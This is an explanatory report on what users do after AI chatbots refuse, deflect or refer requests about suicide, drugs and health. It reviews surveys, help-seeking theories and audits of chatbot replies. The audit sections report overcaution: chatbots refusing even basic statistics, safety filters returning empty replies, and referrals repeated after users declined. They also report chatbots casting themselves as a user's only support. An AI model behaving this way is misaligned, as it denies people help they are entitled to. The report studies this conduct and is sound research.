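# What Users Do After an AI Refuses or Deflects a Request for Help

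## Refusals, referrals and what a user can do next

People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about things they might hesitate to raise with a doctor or a friend, including suicidal thoughts, drugs, sex or a worrying symptom. The companies that make the chatbots train them to limit what they say about some of these subjects and to point people towards professional help. Researchers have built many tests of when a chatbot declines to help, but they know far less about what the person does next.

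A chatbot could reply in at least six ways to a user who has taken a sedative and asks whether it is safe to drink alcohol, or to a user who types that they wish they were dead.

| Reply | To the question about the sedative | To the wish to be dead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer | Explains that both substances slow breathing, that the mixture can kill, and which signs call for an ambulance | Takes up the remark, asks what has happened and whether the person is in danger now |
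| Partial answer | Warns against the mixture but leaves out the reasons and the danger signs | Offers sympathy and general remarks on low mood, and never comes to the suicidal thoughts |
| Deflection | Turns to tips for better sleep | Suggests a walk |
| Bare refusal | States that it cannot discuss drug use | States that it cannot discuss suicide |
| Refusal with referral | Declines, and gives the number of a poison line | Declines, and gives the number of a crisis line |
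| Answer with referral | Gives the full answer and the poison line | Talks about the thoughts and gives the crisis line |

In a refusal, the chatbot declines to give what the person asked for. In a deflection, it replies but avoids the request, by changing the subject or by offering only a generic line such as "see a doctor". In a referral, it recommends contacting a person or service outside the conversation. Referrals and refusals often appear in the same message, but a chatbot can give out a crisis-line number without withholding anything.

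*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed and interviewed users and mental health professionals. It counts as a refusal any reply that fails, openly or not, to engage with a request as the user expected. This includes deflections, which interviewees called "soft" refusals. One interviewee preferred hard refusals because she could at least tell that they had happened. Her remark suggests that asking users about refusals could miss deflections they didn't recognize.

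A single reply can also decline one thing and answer another. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT to respond when someone writes that they want to hurt themselves. The chatbot should give no instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings, and refer them to 988, the suicide and crisis line, in the United States or to Samaritans in Britain. The company also describes a training method called safe completions, which favours a partial or high-level answer over a flat refusal. Whether the chatbot refused therefore depends on what the person wanted from it, so it is more useful to classify each request than each reply.

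### How many people ask

The most widely quoted figure on suicidal users comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a weekly user count of more than 900 million, and NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* multiplies the two to get about 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI has since written of more than a billion users. If a billion people used ChatGPT in one week and the rate held, about 1.5 million of them would have such conversations.

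The rate is less certain than the multiplication makes it look. OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can move the numbers a lot, and that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless user in a thousand would produce a rate of 0.1% from false alarms alone. The rate can also be too low, since a person can be suicidal without writing anything explicit. The order of magnitude is probably right, but nobody can work out from it how many of these people received a refusal.

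Ordinary health questions are far more common. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 34% of 3,488 US adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Of all adults surveyed, 18% used them to get information they felt uncomfortable talking about, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. The health research organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had turned to AI for health advice in the past year and 16% for mental health advice. The mental health share was 28% among adults under 30, and 30% among uninsured people compared with 14% among those with insurance.

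Other surveys report higher percentages mainly because they measure use within a smaller population. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who already use generative AI sought emotional or mental health help from it. Almost half of the users in severe psychological distress did so.

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.2% of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, surveyed in November 2025, had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The same team found 13.1% a year earlier, using slightly different wording. *Use of Generative AI for Substance-Related Information Among Young Adults* (Triguero Roura and Mauro, 2026) reports that 32.3% of 995 Americans aged 18 to 29 had asked AI about drugs or alcohol. The participants were paid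 volunteers from an online panel, who are likely to use AI more than most, so the true share may well be lower. Nearly all of those who had asked wanted to know about risks and other consequences of use, and about half wanted specifics such as dosage.

### Four things a user can do after a refusal

When a chatbot declines a question about a sedative, the person may call a pharmacist or a poison line and get a better answer than the chatbot would have given (redirection). They may take the question to a search engine, a forum, a friend or a different chatbot, any of which may be a worse source (displacement). They may reword the question and ask the same chatbot again (retrying). Or they may drop the matter, for the evening or for years (withdrawal).

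Of these responses, a chatbot company can see only retrying in its own records. With redirection, displacement and withdrawal, the messages stop, and the company can't tell which one happened. Risky conversations could therefore fall after a policy change whether everyone went to a doctor or everyone gave up.

Lumping the paths together can also hide large effects. If a hundred people meet a refusal, twenty might call a doctor they would not otherwise have called, while twenty others might be discouraged from making a call they would have made. The number who reach a doctor would stay the same, so a study that counted only doctor's visits would show no effect, even though the refusal changed what forty people did.

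People also combine the paths. Of the 321 young adults in Triguero Roura and Mauro's sample who had asked AI about drugs or alcohol, 298 had also searched Google on the subject. If AI refused to help this group, they would still have a source they already use, and displacement would take seconds. The harm would then depend on what they found. In one case of displacement with a tolerable outcome, a user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed moved from ChatGPT to Gemini after a series of refusals and got some guidance there, though less than she wanted.

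Redirection is the path most easily overcounted, because it is easy to see that a chatbot made a referral but hard to see whether the person used the service. NPR obtained a chat log of nearly 1,800 pages left by Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. The chatbot had recommended the 988 crisis line, but even with the log, the reporters could not establish whether she ever contacted it.

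### The case for refusing and the case against

Those who favour refusals in sensitive conversations hold that a refusal protects the user and moves them towards qualified people. Several of the mental health professionals in Tang and colleagues' study argued this way. One said that nobody can foresee how a person in crisis will read a generated reply, so a profession bound to do no harm should want the chatbot to defer. Another pointed out that a clinician sits in front of the person and can read their mood. Clinicians also have a graded procedure for suicidal thoughts. They ask about a plan, the intent to carry it out and access to the means, and they step up the response as the answers indicate greater risk. OpenAI has conceded that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken over a long exchange. A conversation that began with a hotline number might then end with an answer the company never meant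 to allow, which a refusal maintained throughout would at least prevent.

Another argument is that people can confide in a chatbot that listens well instead of telling another person. Laura Reiley, Rottenberg's mother, believes this happened to her daughter. She told NPR that without the chatbot, more of the distress would have reached her daughter's best friend, therapist or parents.

The opposing view is that a refusal ends the only conversation the person was willing to have. People often choose a chatbot because something keeps them from seeing a professional. KFF found that, among people who had used AI for health, 36% gave being more comfortable looking things up privately as a major reason, 19% the cost of seeing a provider, and 18% having no regular provider or no appointment. Referring them to a professional sends them back to the obstacle they were trying to avoid. The refusal itself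 may also hurt. A professional in Tang and colleagues' study expected that someone already hopeless would conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Another said that giving only a crisis number could feel like the chatbot hanging up. Most of the professionals knew this and still preferred the referral because they saw it as the lesser risk.

In the survey part of that study, professionals and users rated the psychological impact of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals averaged 4.07 and users averaged 3.64, both near the middle of the scale. With 21 professionals and 32 users, and answers that varied widely within each group, the difference is too small to draw conclusions from.

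For many users, AI is not the only source of help, although much of the argument against refusing assumes it is. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that more than half of recent users research health questions with AI before or after seeing a doctor. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot too. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a Belgian survey by Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 42 of 73 psychology students who used chatbots for support were in treatment or had been.

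However, 35 of those 42 students in treatment had not told their therapist about the chatbot. In McBain and colleagues' survey, 63.3% of the young users had told no one that they asked a chatbot for this kind of advice. Neither finding shows whether they also kept the underlying problem secret.

Each view may be right about different people. A refusal that would leave an uninsured 25-year-old with no one to talk to matters less to a student who sees a therapist every week. The practical disagreement is over how many users are in each situation and whether a chatbot can tell which one a user is in.

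### What the person would have done otherwise

A count of what people did after a refusal doesn't show the refusal's effect without an estimate of how many would have done the same had the chatbot answered. Suppose a company reported that 40% of people who were refused help with a mental health question later saw a professional. KFF found that 42% of all those who had used AI for mental health advice followed up with a mental health professional, and most of them had presumably got an answer, since 85% were at least somewhat satisfied with what they received. By that comparison, the refusals would not have led any more people to see a professional. The comparison is rough, because people who meet refusals are probably in worse shape than the average user, which might make them more or less likely to see one.

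The effect of a refusal also depends on what it is compared with. A refusal may well do better than a reckless answer and worse than a careful one with a referral, so both camps can cite a true result. Having a chatbot that declines certain questions is also different from having no chatbot at all. Reiley's belief about her daughter concerns having no chatbot. A disabled woman whom Tang and colleagues interviewed had considered the same possibility for herself and reached the opposite conclusion. She said losing ChatGPT would not bring her a social life: "It would just mean I was more alone and more sad." Both conclusions are guesses about a life that did not happen, and neither isolates the effect of a refusal.

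Researchers study what users do after a refusal in four main ways. In an audit, they send scripted messages to chatbots and score the replies, which shows how often a chatbot refuses but not what users do next, because no real users are involved. In a survey, they ask people what they did, so the results depend on whether people noticed the refusal, remember what they did and report it honestly. In a randomised trial, they randomly assign people to receive a refusal or an answer, so any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the reply. In a natural experiment, they compare people before and after a change the researchers did not arrange, such as a company tightening its rules overnight or a service closing. This assumes that nothing else relevant changed at the same time.

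## What theories of help-seeking predict

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists developed theories of why people in distress do or don't seek help. Most of these theories imply something about what users will do after an AI refuses them, but the implications differ. *A systematic review of help-seeking interventions* (2012) found that researchers had applied several models to mental health problems and that "none has been widely accepted".

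### From private distress to telling someone

The Australian psychologist Debra Rickwood and her colleagues describe help-seeking as turning a private feeling, step by step, into something shared with another person. *Enhancing Self-Efficacy for Help-Seeking Among Transition-Aged Youth in Postsecondary Settings*, a study protocol that uses the model, lists its four stages. The person becomes aware of a problem that may need help (awareness), puts it into words that others can understand (expression), has a source of help within reach (availability), and is willing to use it and disclose the problem there (willingness). People can move back and forth between stages, and *Autonomy versus support* describes them deciding at each stage whether to go on.

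Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is at the expression stage, perhaps for the first time. Many such messages contain no request. *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses* (2025) applied categories based on Rickwood's model to 4,073 messages about low mood sent to SimSimi, a chatbot for casual conversation, between 2016 and 2021. Of these, 75.3% expressed a depressed feeling and 4.1% asked for ways to cope with depression. The researchers found the messages by searching for words like "sad", which raises the first figure, but they also searched for "advice" and "therapy", so the second is surprisingly low. When a person has only said how they feel, a chatbot that declines to discuss the subject is rejecting the disclosure rather than a request for help.

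The model therefore predicts some withdrawal after a refusal, because the person has expressed a need and received no help. A referral adds information about available help, which is useful only to someone already willing to seek it. The larger risk may be to later help-seeking. *When and how do young people seek professional help* (Rickwood, Deane and Wilson, 2007) reviews evidence that young people who felt unheard, or thought nobody took their problem seriously, came away with worse attitudes to seeking help. *Predictors of not wanting to seek help or information for suicide thoughts* similarly suggests that some people may not want help because they failed to get it before and think asking is futile. It is an open question whether a chatbot's refusal counts as such an experience. A refusal might matter less to a user who thinks of the chatbot as a search engine than to one who has confided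 in it for months.

### Barriers and readiness

Researchers have also asked people what stops them from seeking help. In the Australian national survey that Rickwood and colleagues cite, 38% of adolescents said they would rather solve their own problems, and 18% thought nothing could help. *What are the barriers, facilitators and interventions targeting help-seeking behaviours*, a systematic review of studies of adolescents, found that stigma was the most prominent barrier, followed by negative beliefs about services and their staff. Adults also name cost, and some people fear that disclosure will lead to police involvement or a hospital stay.

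This work predicts that a referral helps when it removes the obstacle stopping a particular person. A phone number helps someone who didn't know whom to call, but not someone who can't afford a therapist. Someone who wants to manage alone will probably look for another self-help tool (displacement).

The most relevant list of barriers comes from Koko, an online service on which users support one another. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, showed crisis services to users whose posts suggested a crisis and asked some of them how likely they were to use these services. Only 21.8% answered "very likely". Among the others, 53.1% chose "I just want to chat" as a reason, 30.7% said their thoughts were too intense, 19.7% did not trust professionals and 13.7% had no phone. The researchers left out one common reason,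 the belief that one is in no real danger and can cope alone, because they saw no way to respond to it in a few sentences without seeming dismissive. The percentages therefore don't measure how often self-reliance was a barrier.

The stages of change model, which psychologists developed to describe how people alter a habit, puts more weight on timing. In contemplation, a person accepts that there is a problem but is not ready to act. In preparation, they work out what to do, and in action they do it. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used these stages to interpret a survey of 53 Americans who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis and interviews with 16 clinicians and advocates. They concluded that users are typically in contemplation when they turn to AI, so an instruction to call a helpline comes too early. The interviewees proposed smaller steps,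 such as naming one person who might be supportive or practising what to say. One interviewee had designed an online quiz for people hesitating to get tested for sexually transmitted infections. Its questions informed them about testing, and the result directed them to a clinic.

On this account, a refusal with a referral should work well for people in the preparation stage and badly for people in contemplation. The prediction is sensible but hard to test. Ajmani and colleagues settled on the stages while analysing the answers, so the good fit doesn't independently confirm the account. The reasoning also risks being circular if researchers infer readiness from whether a person calls the helpline. A fair test would have to measure readiness before the chatbot replied.

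### Suicidal thoughts and the wish for help

Research on help negation found that people look for help less as they feel worse, the opposite of what most theories assume. Wilson and Deane (2010), in *Help-Negation and Suicidal Ideation*, surveyed 302 Australian university students. Those with stronger suicidal thoughts were less inclined to seek help from friends, family or professionals, and more inclined to seek it from no one. Depressive symptoms made the pattern stronger for friends and family.

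If this holds for chatbot users, referrals will help least the people who need them most. A company whose chatbot refuses more firmly as the apparent danger rises would then be relying most on referrals in the cases where they are least effective.

Yakunina and Rogers, in *College Students’ Intentions to Seek Help for Suicidal Ideation*, tested whether attitudes, stigma or perceived support could explain why students with stronger suicidal thoughts were more reluctant to seek help. Among the 321 American undergraduates they studied, these students felt less supported, and this difference statistically accounted for all of their greater reluctance to turn to friends and family. Attitudes and stigma predicted students' intentions to seek professional help but did not explain why the more suicidal students were more reluctant to do so. Wilson, Svenson and Caputi (2013), in *Cognitive, affective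 and social processes involved in help-negation after critical suicidal thoughts*, compared 279 people who had suicidal thoughts with 279 similar people who did not, none of whom were seeking help. Their results also suggested that perceived support played a part, as did difficulty regulating emotion, and that mistaken beliefs were not the main cause. They warned that prevention campaigns aimed mainly at such beliefs might do harm.

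Given these findings, the tone of a refusal matters more than the accuracy of the referral. Correcting a user's beliefs about crisis lines would not make them feel more supported, and a cold reply might make them feel less so.

These studies measured people at a single point in time, so they cannot show what caused what. The two student surveys measured only intentions, so they also cannot show what students did. Someone who has just typed a message to a chatbot differs from a student who intends to tell nobody, because the chatbot user has already sought something. On Koko, Jaroszewski and colleagues found that users' stated likelihood of using a crisis service was unrelated to their suicidal thoughts or level of risk. This is only weak evidence against help negation online, because everyone in the comparison had already written something that suggested a crisis.

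The interpersonal theory of suicide gives a more specific account of how a refusal might hurt. *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide* (Van Orden, Witte and colleagues, 2010) traces the desire for suicide to perceived burdensomeness (the belief that one is a burden on other people) and thwarted belongingness (the feeling of not being part of any group that matters). According to the theory, either state can make a person wish to be dead, and an active desire for suicide arises when both are present and seem permanent. The theory treats the ability to act on that desire separately, as requiring a reduced fear of death and a tolerance of pain.

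Feeling like a burden may be part of why people turn to chatbots. Among Ajmani and colleagues' respondents, 26% had turned to AI because they did not want to burden another person, and 33% because they feared judgement. An AI that refers people who fear being a burden to a friend is asking them to do what they were avoiding, and a refusal could lead them to think they are too much even for a machine. The theory therefore predicts withdrawal, and possibly a stronger wish to die.

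Support for the theory is mixed. Forkmann, Glaesmer and colleagues (2020), in *Interpersonal theory of suicide*, recruited 308 patients from 13 German hospitals after a suicide attempt or severe suicidal thoughts. They obtained complete information over the following year for 175 patients, of whom 43 attempted suicide in that time. Contrary to the theory, the combination of burdensomeness, thwarted belongingness and capability did not predict attempts, but burdensomeness alone did. Each additional standard deviation on the burdensomeness scale was associated with 2.34 times the odds of an attempt. In a review of a decade of research, Chu, Buchman-Schmitt and colleagues (2017), in *The interpersonal theory of suicide*, found that the effects of the theory's combinations were modest and that other combinations of the same variables predicted risk about as well. Burdensomeness therefore deserves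 attention even if the full theory is wrong. But a person's belief that they are a burden may have built up over many years, and these findings don't show that one reply from a chatbot can shift it.

### Resistance to being told no

In 1966, the American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when people believe they are free to do something and someone tries to stop them, they feel an urge to restore that freedom, which he called psychological reactance. They may do the thing anyway, want it more than before, or turn against whoever tried to stop them. The urge is stronger when the freedom is more important to them or the restriction is more forceful.

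Reactance theory predicts that people refused by a chatbot will try again or look for help elsewhere. The effect should be strongest in adults who ask about drugs or sex, believe they have a right to the information, and get a lecture instead. People who wanted comfort have no withheld information to seek, but they may still resent being told to phone someone. One respondent in Ajmani and colleagues' study became frustrated at being told repeatedly to call a helpline and never called, which is equally consistent with reactance and simple disappointment.

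### Where the predictions conflict

Different theories explain how two people can react differently when a chatbot answers the same message by saying that it cannot discuss suicide and giving the number of a crisis line. The stages of change model fits someone who has been thinking about calling somebody all week, for whom the number is the cue she needed. The interpersonal theory fits someone who went to a school counsellor last year, felt brushed off and now believes he is a burden to his family. He takes the reply as confirmation that nobody will help.

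The theories conflict on other points. If barriers keep users from seeking help, the chatbot should persist by asking what is in the way and addressing it. Reactance theory implies that persisting could backfire, at least when it feels like an order. An exchange that leaves the choice to the user might be consistent with both theories.

The theories also allow opposite predictions about the effect of a good chatbot answer. In Rickwood's terms, the answer might give a person practice at expression, making it easier to tell a friend, or it might equally make expression feel complete, so that the person never tells the friend.

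### A model of the four paths

A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on that last disagreement. Sort refused users by the first thing they do, and let *r*, *d*, *t* and *w* be the shares who take redirection, displacement, retrying and withdrawal. Everyone does one of these first, so:

*r* + *d* + *t* + *w* = 1

Each path carries some chance of reaching human help within, say, a month. Human help means talking about the problem with a professional, a crisis line or a trusted person. The overall chance of human help after a refusal, *H*(refusal), is the average of the four paths' chances, weighted by the share of people who take each path. *H*(answer) is the same overall chance for similar people who got an answer. The refusal suppresses help-seeking only if *H*(refusal) is lower than *H*(answer).

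In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, 1,000 users tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and it refuses to help but refers them elsewhere.

| First move after the refusal | Users | Chance of reaching human help | Users who reach it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redirection | 150 | 100% | 150 |
| Displacement | 350 | 20% | 70 |
| Retrying | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Withdrawal | 300 | 5% | 15 |
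| All | 1,000 | 26.5% | 265 |

The chance for redirection is 100% by definition because the better help in this example is a person. The chance for withdrawal is low but not zero because a few users may change their minds within the month.

Whether refusing leads more people to human help depends on how the chatbot would have answered. Suppose 265 of every 1,000 refused users reach human help. If the chatbot's answers are careful and include a referral, and 320 of 1,000 answered users reach human help, refusing means 55 fewer people do. If the answers are comforting enough that many users stop there, and only 200 go on to a person, refusing means 65 more do.

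Now suppose everyone in the second case has another crisis later in the year. Half of the refused users are willing to disclose it to anyone or anything, against 70% of the answered users, and 40% of those who disclose reach human help. The later crisis then adds 200 occasions of help among the refused users and 280 among the answered ones, bringing the totals to 465 and 480, so the refusal looks harmful again. With these numbers, the refused group's lead of 65 from the first crisis disappears once the gap in willingness exceeds about 16 percentage points.

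A defender of refusals could argue that users who got an answer will take their next crisis to the chatbot and again not go on to seek help from a person. If only 30% of their disclosures led them to a person, their total would fall to 410, below the total for users who were refused.

The model counts only contact with people, which is a poor measure for some questions. Someone about to drink alcohol after taking a sedative needs a warning within minutes, from any accurate source. For that user, the outcome to measure would be "learns in time that the mixture can kill" instead of "reaches human help", and displacement to a search engine might be quite a good result.

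### Which of these numbers anyone has measured

In *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues combined 94 studies with more than a million participants and found that 45.9% of those with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had told another person. Results varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 12% to 82%, or from 36% to 56% with outlying studies removed. Disclosure was less common among people who had died by suicide than in community samples, as help negation would predict. The estimate covers disclosure to other people regardless of what someone had previously told a chatbot, so it can't be used for the 50% or the 70% in the example.

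The Koko trial also provides some evidence on referrals, as it measured both stated willingness to use a crisis service and reported uptake, but its users had not been refused help. The closest figure for *H*(answer) is the 42% in KFF's poll who followed up with a professional, though the poll did not single out people in crisis.

No study has yet measured the four shares in a representative group of refused users, or the chance of human help on each path. The effect of a refusal on willingness to disclose next time is the hardest to measure, because researchers would have to assign refusals and answers at random and then follow the same people until their next crisis.

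## Tests of what chatbots do

Most research on how chatbots respond to suicidal thoughts consists of audits, in which researchers score the replies to scripted messages. Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, found 29 papers from 2020 to 2025, 20 of which reported only audits. Audits provide no data on the people who use chatbots, and Kelly and colleagues called for research that follows users in real settings.

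### Questions about suicide

Ryan McBain and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published an early audit of refusals in August 2025. They worked with psychiatrists and psychologists to write 30 questions about suicide and rank them by risk, from requests for general statistics to requests for instructions. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, reports that the team asked each of three chatbots every question 100 times, which produced 9,000 replies. ChatGPT and Claude answered every question in the lowest risk group, and all three chatbots declined the questions in the highest.

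The companies' chatbots differed on questions between those extremes. ChatGPT consistently answered some questions that McBain thought should have raised an alarm. Gemini often declined to give even basic statistics, and McBain told the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Standard, that Google might have "gone overboard". Chatbots that declined usually told the person to turn to a friend, a professional or a hotline. Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor and co-author, criticized this response, saying the chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person".

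By early 2026 the ranking of the companies had changed. In *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), including McBain, sent five chatbots 30 previously vetted questions, apparently the same set as in the earlier audit. They counted a reply as direct if it gave specific information or guidance, but not if it refused, redirected the user to a crisis line or gave general safety language. Claude answered directly 78.1% of the time, Gemini 73.9% and ChatGPT 64.6%. The two audits used different models, so small differences between them mean little, but the change of models does not easily explain Gemini's move from the least likely of three chatbots to answer directly to the second most likely of five.

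A higher rate of direct answers helps people who want statistics but can be harmful when the question is dangerous. Chatbots are still inconsistent in the middle of the risk scale. In the companies' own apps, 48.4% of replies to high-risk questions were direct, compared with 4.6% for very high-risk ones.

Cantor and colleagues also compared chatbot replies in companies' apps or websites with replies through a programming interface. Most people use the apps or websites, which may add their own safeguards. The programming interface lets software developers send messages straight to the underlying model. Across all questions, 77.4% of replies through the programming interface were direct, compared with 62.2% in the apps. The gap was wider for high-risk questions, at 80.1% compared with 48.4%.

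Audits often use programming interfaces because these make it easy to send thousands of messages. Such audits probably understate how often chatbot apps refuse requests. A small company's support chatbot may refuse less often than the apps do, because it may run on the same model without their safeguards.

The researchers chose their questions to cover every level of risk, but real users presumably ask some kinds far more often than others. These percentages therefore don't measure how often chatbots refuse real users' questions about suicide.

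### When someone says they are suicidal

A person who writes that they want to die may not be asking a question, so an audit of such messages has to score more than whether the chatbot answered. In *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had therapists write statements so serious that an American therapist who heard one might have a legal duty to act, then sent them to six models. One statement described voices that told the person to do awful things. ChatGPT replied that it was sorry but "unable to provide the support you need", and recommended a mental health professional, which is a refusal with referral. Every ChatGPT reply in this test expressed empathy, so scoring only the tone would have missed the refusal. Fewer than half of the replies named the danger the person had described.

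In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues tested one model in longer conversations. In July 2025, 43 American therapists and trainees played fictional clients who disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt, one per message. They scored 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Nearly all the replies expressed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out to someone, but only 14% invited the client to say more about the problem.

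These invitations became rarer as the disclosures mounted. A message about past self-harm had an estimated chance of about 5% of drawing an invitation when it opened the conversation and 0.8% when it came seventh. Over the same messages, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk. A user could easily take this combination as a rejection. But each message both added a disclosure and lengthened the conversation, so the design can't separate the two effects. Judd and colleagues also tested only one model, which few people use for support.

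The most detailed results on current models come from *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, most of them three messages long. For each conversation, a clinician settled on a list of usually about ten things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. A language model drafted most of the lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added many of their own. Rein and colleagues then ran 25 models through the conversations, and a panel of three language models checked each final reply against the list for that conversation. The best model earned 88.4% of the available weight and the median model 71.4%.

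Across the 25 models and repeated runs, there were 36,337 conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis, meaning that its reply met every item on the list about recognition. In 12,824 of these (35.3%), the reply missed at least one action the clinician had specified for getting the person to help, such as naming a particular crisis service. This rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest.

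Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the flawed conversations and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and 77.0% named a crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5% offered no route. If that sample is representative, about 2% of the recognised conversations (5.5% of 35.3%) contained no referral. Most of the replies were generic where the clinician had wanted something specific. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, an earlier reply had offered a route to help but the final one did not.

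The models did best on criteria that called for restraint. The median model met 98.2% of the weighted criteria on not moralising and 94.5% of those on avoiding harmful content, but only 46.0% of those on calming the situation. The models also didn't give blanket refusals when the user's intent to do harm was explicit. The flat refusals that worried people in 2025 therefore seem to have become uncommon in this kind of conversation, at least when models are accessed through programming interfaces.

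The service running one of the models returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The filter blocked 34.2% of the conversations in a category of escalating agitation and 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A benchmark that checked only for harmful content would have passed all of these empty replies, even though each one in effect refused the user without offering so much as a phone number.

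Rein and colleagues also tested whether the models were capable of the behaviour missing from their replies. They showed each of 22 models its own reply, which had failed a criterion, beside one that met it, and asked which was the better message to send. In cases accounting for 85.0% of the weight the models had lost, they did not choose the reply that met the criterion, but could identify it once they were told the criterion. Training may have given the models a different standard from the clinicians'. The clinicians may also have required too much in some conversations. The benchmark can't settle this, because nobody in distress read either reply.

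### After the user says no to a referral

Most audits stop once the chatbot refers the user to outside help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the user declines. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, 150 with each. A simulated user opened by expressing a passive wish to be dead, a thought of killing themselves, or an intention to do so. Once the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, first with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." If the next reply still contained a referral, the user declined again, up to ten times. The user then asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history.

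Nepal and colleagues defined a referral broadly, to include naming a crisis line, suggesting the user turn to a friend, or telling the user not to be alone. Their main measure, persistence, was the number of declined referrals, from 0 to 10, after which the chatbot still recommended outside help.

The chatbots' first replies contained a referral in 99.7% of conversations, and nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource. The chatbots diverged once the user declined. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept making referrals through an average of 9.94 rejections, compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5. Eight of the chatbots stopped suggesting outside help after the first "no" in at least half of their conversations, but 27.4% of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth. Price and prominence did not predict persistence, since the companies' flagship models were among both the most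 and the least persistent.

The table shows seven of the 17. The first two columns of figures are shares of conversations, and the last two are shares of the replies sent while the user was declining.

| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten declined referrals | Recommended help after the change of subject | Asked about the user's safety | Offered to go on talking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
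| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 82.0% | 11.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 97.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 54.7% | 99.2% | 94.6% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 34.0% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 1.3% | 83.5% | 97.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Persistence in repeating a referral was not a reliable sign of good care. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referral almost every time, but it rarely asked whether the user was safe and almost never offered to continue. Only repeating a referral to someone who has just asked to keep talking is close to a deflection. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral at once, but it asked about safety in every reply, and in 76.0% of conversations it recommended help again after the subject had changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose persistence score was close to Claude's,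 also dropped the referral early but almost never came back to it.

Nepal and colleagues were most troubled by the role that the less persistent chatbots took on. Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner tended to present themselves more often as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers, and when the user declined them it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." Programmes that train ordinary people to help someone who is suicidal aim for them to connect the person with help rather than become that help themselves. The script may have encouraged the chatbots to take on this role, though, because the first two things the user said in declining were that they would rather talk to the chatbot and that it was the only one they could talk to.

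Chatbots persisted slightly more when the danger was greater. On average, they kept making referrals through 1.26 more refusals after a statement of suicidal intent than after a passive wish to be dead. Severity made more difference after the subject changed. Chatbots returned to the referral in 68.4% of conversations that opened with a statement of intent and 40.0% of those that opened with a passive wish.

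Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. The scripted user messages gave chatbots openings to ask, such as saying that talking to someone else wouldn't fix this or that nobody would understand. Users would often have had an answer, since people on Koko who were unsure about using a crisis service could usually pick a reason from a list. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues describe VERA-MH, a scoring guide under which addressing such barriers is best practice and repetitive replies lower a chatbot's score. Few of the chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' audit would do well on both barriers and repetition.

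Five of the chatbots were available in two consecutive versions, and in all five pairs the newer version persisted less. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs and slightly in the Gemini pair, which started near the maximum. The two Claude pairs were already near the minimum. Nepal and colleagues could not tell why persistence fell. Companies may have trained the newer versions to repeat themselves less because users complained, or the change may be a side effect of other training. With the newer versions, someone who declines a crisis line is less likely to see it again in the next message.

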